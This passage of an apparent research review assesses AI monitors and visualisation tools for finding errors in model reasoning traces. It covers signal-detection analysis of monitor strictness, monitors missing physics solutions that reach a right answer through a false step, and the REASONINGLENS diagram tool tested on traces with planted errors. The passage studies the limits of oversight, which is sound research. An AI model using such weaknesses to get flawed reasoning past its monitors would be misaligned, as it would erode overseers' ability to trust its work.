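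*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of wrong recommendations that the monitor rejects, *F* is its false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A lower *c* means a stricter monitor. The researchers conclude that longer traces made the monitors stricter but no worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

When *H* is close to 100%, though, a change in *H* of less than one percentage point can change *d*′ substantially. Suppose *F* rises from 39% to 60%. If *H* stays at 99%, *d*′ falls from 2.61 to 2.07, but if *H* rises to 99.9%, *d*′ rises to 2.84. An experiment with 19 tasks can hardly distinguish the two cases, so longer traces may also have made the monitors somewhat worse at the job.

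Monitors do much worse when they have to follow an argument. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't plant any errors, but physicists and AI reviewers found a false step in 107 solutions. Eight AI monitors then looked for errors, given only the question and the solution. Their balanced accuracy, which gives flawed and sound solutions equal weight, averaged 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

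Telling the monitors the correct answer raised this to 80%, mainly because they could compare it with each solution's final answer. They caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step. When Yeadon and colleagues told monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the correct answer.

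The experts found the task difficult too. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where it first went wrong.

### A display with two levels

Some tools let a reader move between an overview and the details. One of them is *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which turns a long trace into a diagram as follows:

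1. It cuts the trace at phrases that often signal a change of direction, such as "wait" or "alternatively".
2. A language model groups the pieces into larger blocks and labels each one, for example as a reasoning step, a check or an intermediate answer.
3. Links between blocks show where the reasoning moved forward, checked a result or returned to an earlier point.
4. Inside each block, a second diagram shows smaller operations, such as recalling a fact or doing a calculation.

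A separate part of the tool searches the trace for errors and can use outside software to check them.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the tool on 130 traces in which GPT-5.4 had labelled the structure and planted errors, with people reviewing the results. Five models took turns running the tool. On average, they gave 75% of the blocks they had correctly located the right label. To compare the overall diagrams, the researchers used

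similarity = 1 − *d* / *Z*

where *d* is the number of edits needed to turn one diagram into the other and *Z* is the total number of blocks and links in both. The average was 70%, which is less impressive than it sounds. A diagram with the right shape and a wrong label on every block and link would still score at least 50%.

The error finder's overall F1 score ranged from 66% to 82%, depending on the model. It did best on unsafe content (90–98%) and worst on logical errors (35–60%), which readers of a long argument may need the most help finding.

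One trace calculates the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. The planted error gives the integral of *x* from 0 to ½ as ¼ instead of ⅛. The overview labels that passage only as an intermediate answer, so a reader would have to open the block to see the mistake. The evaluation had no human readers, so it can't show whether people would open the right block or whether a tidy diagram would make them overconfident.

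### How far these results apply to the model's own reasoning

In the studies by Zhou and Grunde-McLaughlin, all displays of a given problem came from the same solution or recorded run, so the results measure the effect of presentation. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a separate solution for each format, which came closer to varying the reasoning. But GPT-5 reasons in hidden text before it writes, so the six solutions could be different accounts of much the same reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game changed the solutions through training, but it changed their length, wording and steps at the same time.

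Some of these findings probably also apply to high-level arguments that a model produces itself. A person who accepts a summary because the process looks reasonable may accept such an argument for the same reason. But when an interface condenses a detailed trace, the reader can still open the details, whereas a model that goes straight to the colour argument leaves no search log to open, so the reader has to judge whether colour was the right feature to keep.

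None of these experiments tested that judgement. Researchers could show people the colour proof and a flawed argument about stripes, which includes the false claim that every domino covers one square of each colour. If both had the same length and format, neither could explain a difference in how often people accepted them. Beger and colleagues judged abstractions when they classified ConceptARC rules by hand, but they already knew which concept each task's designers intended.
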